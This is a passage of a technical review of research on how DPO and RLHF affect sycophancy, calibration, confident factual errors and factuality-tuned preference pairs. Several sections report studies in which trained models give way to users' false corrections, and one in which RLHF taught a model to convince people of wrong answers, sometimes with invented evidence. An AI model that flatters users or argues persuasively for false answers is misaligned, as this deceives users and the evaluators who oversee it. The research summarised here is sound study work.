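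The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, and in those the chosen and rejected answers both complied. The behaviour probably came from the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, the large Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

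When the experiment was repeated with 15 combinations of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate (R² = 0.76). SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other preference methods, including KTO and IPO, produced at least as large an increase as DPO. The increase therefore depends more on the comparison with the rejected answers than on the content of the chosen ones.

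DPO can also make a model less sycophantic. The official Tülu 3 8B became slightly less sycophantic after DPO, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also found that Tülu 3 became less sycophantic after DPO, using a different test in which the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". But OLMo 2 abandoned a larger share of its correct answers after every training stage, including DPO. Both models already abandoned correct answers after SFT, so DPO changed how often they did this rather than introducing the behaviour.

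### What raters reward

If raters consistently preferred true answers, truth would be one of the differences between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a refusal is seldom the right response, so the result may exaggerate how much raters dislike an honest "I don't know".

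In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their annotations with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

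Raters also favor answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic for 23 features, then predicted from the labels which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

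Automated raters have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and used the preference model behind Claude 2 to score two answers to each, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and a truthful one. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, the agreeing answer scored higher in 95% of cases. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used a similar preference model to pick each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

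There is less evidence on length. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that users may prefer longer and more confident answers to concise or cautious ones of similar quality, but it does not measure the effect.

Training on such preferences can make false answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. With a reward model based on public ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers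 before and 70.2% after. With a reward model built for the task, the acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. After training, some of the model's arguments relied on invented evidence. The study used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and the answers were in the passage rather than the model's memory, so the results don't measure DPO's effect on factual recall.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that the effect of a small bias depends on how common the favored trait already is. In the ideal solution that RLHF and DPO share, if answers with any given trait earn a reward that is higher by d, training multiplies the odds of that trait by e^(d/β). With d = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a trait present in half of a model's answers rises to 73%, but one present in 2% rises only to about 5%. Raters produce this reward difference if they prefer the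 trait just 52.5% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident in its knowledge. The same arithmetic applies if the trait is giving an answer instead of abstaining. A slight preference for answers would have the most influence on questions where the model is about equally likely to answer or abstain. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so the size of these changes is only illustrative.

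### Pairs about facts the model does not know

Suppose the preference data include questions about the birth years of little-known village doctors, and the model has learned none of them. What it can learn from the pairs depends on how the answers differ:

| Chosen | Rejected | What many such pairs can teach |
|---|---|---|
| "1871", which is true | "1874", which is false | Individual years, by rote |
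| "1874", which is false | "I don't know" | To guess |
| "I don't know" | "1874", which is false | To abstain |
| A long, assured life story | A short, cautious one | To write long, assured stories |

In the first row, learning that one doctor was born in 1871 reduces the loss on one pair and doesn't help with the next doctor. Learning a habit, such as always giving a year or always sounding certain, reduces the loss on every pair in which the chosen answer has that feature. If the true answers in a data set also tend to be longer or more assured, the model can reduce the loss by learning to give longer or more assured answers, and can then do the same for doctors whose birth years it hasn't learned. In the second row, this can happen even if true answers don't tend to be longer or more assured, because a rater who can't check the year and dislikes refusals will choose the answer that gives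 a year, even when the year is wrong.

Displacement adds another risk for the pair in the first row. The two answers differ only in the year, so lowering the probability of 1874 may also lower that of 1871 and shift probability to a third, incorrect year. Razin and colleagues did not study such pairs separately, so how often this happens is unknown.

Training on the third row teaches a model the right habit for these doctors, but the model may also apply it to people it does know about. Kang and colleagues' SFT experiments suggest that the pairs would have to match the gaps in that model's knowledge to prevent this.

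Yuan and colleagues sort facts by what the model knows before they build preference pairs. They ask the model repeatedly whether a statement is true, then class the fact as known if every reply is right, unknown if none is, and potentially known if the replies vary. They build pairs only from the potentially known facts, using the model's own right and wrong replies. The model already gets these facts right some of the time, so DPO can make an existing answer more likely rather than teach a new one. Factuality-aware DPO, the variant that Chaduvula and colleagues tested, instead uses truth labels to fix pairs in which the preferred answer is less accurate than the rejected one.

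## Does preference fine-tuning make false answers more confident?

In 2023 OpenAI found that post-training had damaged GPT-4's calibration. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse in the finished model, which had been trained with RLHF. The same training greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, so a model can choose fewer false answers while its probabilities become a worse guide to which answers are false. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also found poor calibration in several models trained with RLHF or DPO (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, 2025).

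This matters for any system that withholds low-confidence answers, because it will miss errors that the model is sure of.

### Tülu 3 from base model to final model

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors at each stage of training. They used 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. PopQA draws its questions from the Wikidata database, and many concern obscure subjects. They measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987, but the capital is Regina. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors by hand and confirmed 493, so few are grading mistakes.

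The most useful results are for Tülu 3 8B, because its developers published the model after every stage of training:

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number of confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 852 | 13% |

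Confident errors rose at every training stage. DPO added 363 confident errors, almost half of the total increase, although SFT produced the largest relative increase. The rise under RLVR fits *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which found that this kind of training makes models more overconfident on math problems.

The number of confident right answers also rose, and by much more. DPO added about 1,790 of them, so about 17% of the answers it brought above the threshold were wrong. The share was about 11% for SFT and about 24% for RLVR, so each stage raised the model's confidence less selectively than the one before. A user who trusted only confident answers would have many more to use after training, but errors would be three times as common among them.

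A three-token answer that just meets the threshold, with a mean token probability of 0.95, has a probability of only about 86% as a whole, so even a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of such answers. The final model's error rate of 13% is just within this limit. But many of its confident answers must have probabilities well above the minimum, so it is probably overconfident, though by less than the 0.95 threshold suggests.

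Huang and colleagues do not report the total number of wrong answers at each Tülu 3 stage. DPO may have made existing errors more confident, replaced low-confidence correct answers with confident wrong ones, or done both.

### Answer length

The Tülu 3 comparison is fairly clean because the average answer stayed between about 2.5 and 3.5 tokens. In a second series of checkpoints, which leads from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr, the length changed considerably:

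| Checkpoint | Tokens in right answers | Tokens in wrong answers | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Mistral 7B) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 186 |
| After SFT | 9.6 | 12.5 | 13 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 29.3 | 40.9 | 655 |

Confident errors seem to fall by 93% after SFT and then rise 50-fold after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to longer answers. After SFT, the model replies in full sentences, which can be worded in several natural ways, and this lowers the mean probability. At a threshold of 0.80, however, the SFT model has slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

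Length can also push the measure the other way. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.30 and every other token 0.99. In a three-token answer, the geometric mean is 0.67. In a 40-token answer that repeats the question and adds stock phrases, it is 0.96. The longer answer counts as confident even though the model was unsure of the name. Some of Zephyr's 655 confident errors could be of this kind.

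As a check that does not depend on length, Huang and colleagues measured entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. Entropy fell from 3.15 in the base model to 0.70 in Zephyr. But a full-sentence reply often opens with a word such as "The", and certainty about that word is weak evidence of certainty about the name that follows. The check works better for Tülu 3, whose answers usually consist of just the name. Its entropy fell from 3.63 to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after RLVR.

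### Conflicting results for finished chat models

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their chat versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the chat versions. The rate was highest for moderately to very obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

However, the paper's two sets of results for these comparisons disagree. One is the main table, and the other is a breakdown by benchmark that covers four of the five pairs. In the table below, the breakdown's accuracy figures combine its PopQA and TriviaQA results.

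| Model, base → chat | Accuracy, main table | Accuracy, breakdown | Confident errors, main table | Confident errors, breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 47.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 63 → 1,630 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 39.3% → 51.3% | 38 → 596 | 23 → 672 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 41.2% → 51.4% | 50 → 1,768 | 92 → 924 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 47.1% → 56.9% | 104 → 2,061 | 113 → 1,130 |

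The chat versions are 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the base models in the main table but 10 to 12 points more accurate in the breakdown. A drop in accuracy would mean that post-training damaged the models' recall as well as their calibration, whereas a gain would mean that the chat models knew or retrieved more but were too confident in their wrong answers. Different prompts or scoring rules could explain the conflict, but the paper does not reconcile the figures.

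Confident errors rise at least tenfold for the base-to-chat pairs in both the main table and the breakdown, so the direction of that result is fairly reliable, but its size is not. The increase for Qwen3-8B is 35-fold in the main table and tenfold in the breakdown. Even the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38, 23 or 63 confident errors, depending on the table.

### How much comes from the chat template?

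A chat model normally receives a question inside a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template alone could make a model sound surer, so Huang and colleagues also tested three chat models without it:

| Model | Base model | Chat model with template | Chat model without template | Share of the increase that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
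| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase. By their own counts, however, the template accounts for most of it in Llama and Qwen, and about half in Mistral. Without the template, the count is still 4 to 14 times the base model's.

Another weakness of the test is that the base models received two solved examples and an instruction to give only the name, while the chat models without the template received only the question. Solved examples can change both the form of an answer and its probability, so the last two columns do not cleanly separate the effect of the template from that of the weights.

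Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, avoided this problem by giving each base model and its chat version the same prompt. They then tested the chat version again with its template. They used MMLU questions and six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Average ECE was 6.2 percentage points for the base models, 19.3 for the chat models without the template and 22.0 with it, so training accounted for more than four fifths of the increase.

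The two studies measure different things. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of four answer letters, and average calibration can change little even when many answers cross a threshold of 0.95. Their study is the better-controlled test of the narrower question of whether the weights themselves become less calibrated. The loss of calibration varied greatly between models. Without the template, ECE rose from 5.7 to 8.0 points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 38.4 in Gemma 3 4B. None of the six comparisons separates SFT from preference fine-tuning, so they don't establish how much each contributed.

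### Where the confidence appears in the network

To find out where the confidence arises, Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal state at each layer into a guess at the next token. They selected answers with a final probability of at least 0.95. For about the first 85% of the layers, the leading guess had a raw score barely higher than the runner-up's. The gap grew to more than four points in the last few layers.

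This pattern also appears in correct answers and in the base model. In the chat version of Mistral, which has 32 layers, the final answer took a lasting lead at layer 28.4 on average when it was wrong and 27.3 when it was right. In the base model, the averages were 27.9 and 27.2. Because the analysis included only answers that ended with a high probability, the gap was also certain to be large by the last layer. The analysis shows at which layers the confidence appears, but it does not show that preference fine-tuning caused it.

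In another, more informative test, they trained simple classifiers to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the model's internal state. At layer 24, the AUROC was 0.781 for the version they label as the base model and 0.786 after ten rounds of DPO. After DPO, the internal state still contained usable information about which answers were false, as in the studies of unfamiliar names described earlier, but the output probabilities reflected it poorly.

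### Does the DPO loss explain the rise?

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that DPO never stops widening the margin, as described earlier. They present a proof that this drives a model towards certainty about facts it never learned, but the conclusion does not follow:

- The margin can grow even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as likelihood displacement shows.
- A user's question is usually not in the preference data. Whether confidence rises there depends on what the model generalizes from the pairs, which the proof does not cover.
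- The loss for SFT also keeps pushing until the example answer has a probability of 1. A push that never stops therefore cannot by itself explain why DPO would be worse than SFT.

Qwen3-8B does not fit the theory well. When Huang and colleagues trained it with DPO, the gap between its two leading first tokens did not widen uncontrollably as it had in Mistral. They attribute this to the model's high initial uncertainty, but their proof concerns the facts about which the starting model is most uncertain, so high uncertainty should have made the problem worse.

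Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based more on observation. If raters prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, a calibrated model of their preferences would also favour it 70% of the time. Preference training often makes the model favour it far more strongly, which they call preference collapse. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. The poor calibration on unseen exam questions is evidence for this, though it could have other causes.

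Reward models used in RLHF may contribute to overconfidence in false answers. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. A chat model trained on these scores learns to express more confidence.

### Putting a cap on the margin

If unlimited margins cause confident errors, limiting them should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with a capped version of DPO:

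loss = −ln σ(min(βm, M)), where M = 3.8 × e^(−H/ln V)

Here m is the DPO margin, H is the entropy of the reference model's first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βm exceeds the cap M, the pair no longer affects training. When the reference model is certain of its first token (H = 0), the cap is 3.8, which corresponds to a 98% chance that the chosen answer is preferred. The cap falls as H rises.

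The adjustment for uncertainty is small. With Mistral's vocabulary and an entropy of 3, the cap is about 2.85, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, almost all the reduction in confident errors came from having a cap at all. Ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed cap produced 142, and nine versions with an adjustable cap each produced between 138 and 143.

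For the main experiment, they started with Mistral 7B Instruct, a finished chat model that already made 1,615 confident errors. They trained it on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, repeating the pairs up to ten times.

| Passes over the pairs | DPO: accuracy | DPO: confident errors | DPO: ECE | Capped: accuracy | Capped: confident errors | Capped: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
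| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

After one pass, ordinary DPO had added only 15 confident errors, an increase of about 1%, though in another table the increase is 26. With β at 0.20, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, confident errors fell slightly to 1,595. They rose to 1,701 with β at 0.05, and to 1,718 with a different set of preference pairs, from Anthropic. These changes are all much smaller than the rise from 258 to 621 in Tülu 3, whose developers used a full preference recipe on a model that had only been through SFT.

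The cap's headline 35% reduction comes from the eighth pass. By then ordinary DPO had also lost almost four percentage points of accuracy, so the comparison is with a badly overtrained model. Stopping after one pass would have given the same accuracy as the capped model at eight passes, with only 71 more confident errors. The cap helps when training runs too long, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit in a short run.

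Calibration still worsened with the cap. Between the first and tenth passes, the capped model made 111 fewer confident errors (those above 0.95), but its ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363. Its accuracy did not change, so its confidence must have moved further from its accuracy somewhere below 0.95, which the count of confident errors does not cover.

The exact figures are uncertain here too. The paper gives conflicting counts of confident errors for the second, third and fifth passes, so the table above omits them. It also gives the ECE after one pass of ordinary DPO as both 0.282 and 0.377. In another run, apparently on Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, one pass of DPO left 102 confident errors and two passes left 132. The main Tülu 3 comparison has 258 confident errors before any DPO, so the two tests must differ in more than the training.

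### One model, three kinds of training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO in *Know When You're Wrong*. Starting from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct, they trained with each method for 1,600 steps on the same questions, 5,000 from each of seven tasks. The tasks included news classification, common-sense questions, math problems, and TriviaQA with and without supplied documents.

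For classification tasks, Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For math and TriviaQA, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". This differs from the probability of the answer itself, which Huang and colleagues used.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average AUROC | Average ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE |
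|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.908 | 0.050 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.851 | 0.172 |

(TriviaQA here is the version without supplied documents.)

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make confidence less reliable. SFT was clearly best, but the results do not show that DPO did harm. The DPO model had a lower ECE than the original model, which they attribute to higher accuracy. On TriviaQA, however, both ECE and AUROC improved even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%. The fall in average AUROC came almost entirely from the math problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629.

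Confident errors on TriviaQA became rarer after DPO. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the original model, seven groups had an average confidence above 0.95, and about 31% of the answers in them were wrong. After DPO, five groups had an average confidence that high, and about 17% of their answers were wrong. Confident errors therefore fell from roughly 22% of all questions to 8%.

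The preference pairs probably explain the difference from Tülu 3. For questions about whether an answer was correct, the chosen reply was the true verdict and the rejected reply was the false one. The model learned directly from these pairs when to be confident. For the TriviaQA questions, the rejected reply was an empty string, so the model learned only to answer rather than say nothing. Ordinary preference data contains fewer pairs of either kind.

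The original model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures how each method changes an overconfident model. The Tülu 3 checkpoints show how DPO changes a model that has just finished SFT.

The DPO model's confidence was still too extreme. Four of the ten groups had an average confidence of 0.000, although 14% to 27% of their answers were right. The five most confident groups all averaged 1.000. Scores this extreme divide the answers into two sets but give little information about the differences within each.

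### Can recalibration undo the harm?

After SFT, the same model gave much more graded confidence. Raising the threshold below which a TriviaQA answer counted as doubtful from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of doubtful answers only from 25% to 31% before SFT, but from under 2% to 84% after it. A developer could therefore use the threshold to choose how cautious to be. AUROC also improved, so SFT did more than lower every confidence by the same amount.

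Xiao and colleagues obtained similar results by fine-tuning models on questions with known answers after RLHF or DPO. Their method can also group questions by the model's confidence, measure the accuracy in each group and train the model's confidence to match it. This reduced expected calibration error from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. They argue that below a certain level of accuracy, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and that most models are in this range after preference training. If fine-tuning for accuracy continues too long, calibration and accuracy start to conflict.

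In both studies, the test questions were the same kind as the new training questions, so good calibration on them does not guarantee good calibration on obscure biographies or invented festivals.

Developers can also use the model from before preference training to improve calibration. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier averaged a model's weights from before and after alignment. Some of the mixtures recovered much of the lost calibration and were more accurate than either original. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the pretrained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. These results suggest that much of the lost calibration can be recovered.

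DPO itself can improve calibration if the preference pairs differ only in stated confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a model attach a confidence to every claim in a long answer. The rejected version in each pair is the model's own output, and the chosen version is the same text with the mismatched confidences corrected. Because the claims are identical, the model can't reduce the loss by changing which claims it makes. Training made the model less confident in false claims and more confident in true ones.

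Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's can reduce overconfidence without training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting it as the user's reduced ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 when confidence was the probability of "true", still above the base models' 0.096. When the models chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high", ECE fell from 0.501 to 0.240, below the base models' 0.340. But confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike, and the models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options still added up to well over 100%.

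Other remedies that don't change the model's weights did worse in Huang and colleagues' tests. When they resampled answers to questions the models had confidently answered wrong, Mistral repeated the same false answer 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%, so checking for disagreement between answers would miss most of these errors. Prompting Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. That model's confident answers are right almost three times as often as they are wrong, so in ordinary use the prompt would remove more right answers than false ones.

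## Do preference pairs chosen for accuracy reduce factual errors?

Preference pairs chosen for accuracy often reduce factual errors in long answers to questions like those in training, but the reported reductions vary widely, and an independent comparison found much smaller ones. In this approach, called factuality tuning, an automatic check scores the accuracy of several answers to the same prompt, and DPO trains on pairs in which the more accurate answer is the chosen one.

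### How the pairs are made

Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one biography, so labelling thousands of pairs by hand would be slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the work in four steps:

1. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims.
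3. A scoring method rates each claim, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. Every two answers to a prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. Answers with equal scores form no pair.

Ten biographies per person give up to 45 pairs for each of the 296 people in the training set. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses finer labels that mark accuracy within each answer.

One way to score a claim is to check it against a reference text. Tian and colleagues used a small model trained for fact-checking, which decides whether Wikipedia supports the claim. Suppose a model writes three answers about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma:

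| Answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yo-Yo Ma, born in Paris in 1955, plays the cello." | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| B: "Yo-Yo Ma, born in Paris in 1951, plays the flute." | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| C: a longer life story | 8 | 6 | 75% |

This gives three pairs: A over B, A over C, and C over B. Answer C contains twice as many true facts as A, but A ranks higher because C also contains two false ones. Many pairs of this kind would teach a model to write less.

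The other way to score an answer needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the 20 answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose 19 answers give Paris as the birthplace, 12 give 1955 as the birth year and all 20 give the cello as the instrument. Answer A's score is the average of the three, (0.95 + 0.60 + 1.00) ÷ 3 = 0.85.

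Answer B also scores 0.85, because its claims lead to the same three questions. The method measures how sure the model is about a subject, and doesn't compare the claim with the most common answer. It can teach a model to write about subjects it is sure of. But A and B would not form a pair, because their scores are equal, so the model would not learn from them to write "cello" instead of "flute".

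Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, avoided this problem by asking the model whether each claim was true. The claim's score is the probability the model gives to "true", so a model that has learned that Ma plays the cello should give the flute claim a low score.

### Early results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues tested their method on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B:

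| Model | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| SFT on the task | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with consistency scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with Llama 2 Chat, the model trained on Wikipedia scores had a 58% lower error rate on biographies (10.5% of claims instead of 25.2%) and a 40% lower one on medical questions. The SFT model is a fairer baseline because it was also trained on the test task, while Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant. Compared with the SFT model, wrong biography claims fell by more than 60% and right ones rose by 40%, so the model did not improve by saying less. The model trained on consistency scores also made fewer wrong claims, but it made slightly fewer right ones too.

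The method helped less when the model was already a chat assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 Chat using Wikipedia scores, wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, but only from 5.5 to 5.25 per medical answer. This test is closer to what a developer would face when repairing an existing chat model.

Paid evaluators confirmed the main effect on an older model, Llama 1 7B. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. GPT-4 rated 31 of 40 answers from the preference-tuned model as less conversational than the SFT model's. The test covered only well-known people and common medical conditions, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

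Zhang and colleagues found that models were overconfident when judging their own claims, so they first trained the model as a judge on about 82,000 prompts. They labelled its sampled answers by comparing them with known correct ones. Although the model then judged its own claims, its training as a judge still depended on outside answers.

With this judge, Llama 2 7B's FActScore on biographies rose from 40.5% to 46.5%, meaning that a larger share of its claims were right. Right claims rose from 8.8 to 12.1 per biography, but wrong ones also rose, from 12.7 to 14.4. The results for Llama 1 7B were better, as wrong claims fell from 16.9 to 13.5 and right ones rose slightly.

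The quality of such pairs depends on how well the model can judge its own claims. The trained judge's AUROC was 0.85 on common-sense questions but 0.60 on medical exam questions. The pairs may therefore be least reliable in specialist subjects, where false claims can do the most harm.

After training on prompts from TruthfulQA, the share of Llama 2's written answers on that benchmark that were both true and informative rose from 39% to 53%. The share that were true rose less, from 50% to 55%, so much of the gain came from answers being more informative.

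### More accurate training answers can make a model less accurate

The obvious way to improve preference pairs is to improve the chosen answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. The chosen answers were biographies of 500 people that the model wrote while looking up documents, and the rejected answers were biographies it wrote from memory. They compared these with pairs in which both answers came from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was chosen.

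| Source of the answers | FActScore after SFT | FActScore after DPO | Right claims after DPO | Wrong claims after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen written with documents, rejected from memory | 35.7% | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| Both from memory | 37.9% | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |

The biographies written with documents were more accurate than those written from memory (55.4% against 39.1%), but training the model to prefer them made it much worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the preferred biographies that the model did not know. It could copy the detailed style but not the knowledge behind it. The two kinds of biography also differed in style, so the result also fits Blank and colleagues' finding that DPO can pick up any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Most later methods use the model's own answers as both chosen and rejected examples.

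### Accuracy and helpfulness

Biographies are a simple case because accuracy is what matters most. A general assistant must also write stories and give advice, so Lin and colleagues next trained Llama 2 70B on varied requests. In the ordinary version of the training, the SFT model itself scored answers for how well they followed instructions. In the accuracy version, a checker with access to documents scored the share of true claims, but only in answers to requests that called for facts.

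FLAME, the combined method, uses both kinds of pair. In the SFT stage, it also replaces human-written answers to factual requests with the pretrained model's own answers, to avoid training the model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining. The table gives results for biographies and a win rate, on 805 general requests, against the model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Training | FActScore | Right claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
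|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO for accuracy | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME's SFT alone | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME (its SFT, then DPO for both) | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

DPO for helpfulness made biographies 22% longer and added about eight wrong claims and 3.5 right ones to each. DPO for accuracy made them 5% shorter and removed wrong claims, but the resulting model was less helpful on general requests. FLAME did better than ordinary DPO on both accuracy and helpfulness.

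The comparison with FLAME's own SFT stage is less favourable. On biographies, the DPO stage added six correct claims and nine wrong ones, and the FActScore fell. Most of FLAME's advantage on biographies came from the changed SFT data. On general factual requests, however, DPO reduced errors without losing detail, as wrong claims fell from 27.7 to 25.5 per answer and correct ones rose from 18.3 to 24.1.

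Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the 70B models using substitutes for the unreleased reward models, and measured helpfulness with a newer judge. FLAME's advantage over ordinary DPO on biographies was 2.6 points, less than half the published 5.6. Its win rate was 37.7%, so the finding that FLAME improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness did not hold. The substitutes may account for part of the difference. The DPO stage again did not improve accuracy on biographies, with a FActScore of 54.6% before it and 54.2% after.

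### F-DPO: correcting existing pairs

Making new pairs from a model's own answers takes many samples and checks. F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), which Chaduvula and colleagues introduced in January 2026, instead corrects a data set of ordinary preference pairs. Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if a judge finds it factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference between the rejected and chosen answers is

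Δh = h_l − h_w

If Δh is −1, the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, so F-DPO swaps them, which is called label flipping. For example, raters might prefer a confident answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra", and the swap would make "Canberra" the chosen answer. If both answers are true or both are false, F-DPO keeps the original preference, so pairs of two false answers stay in the data.

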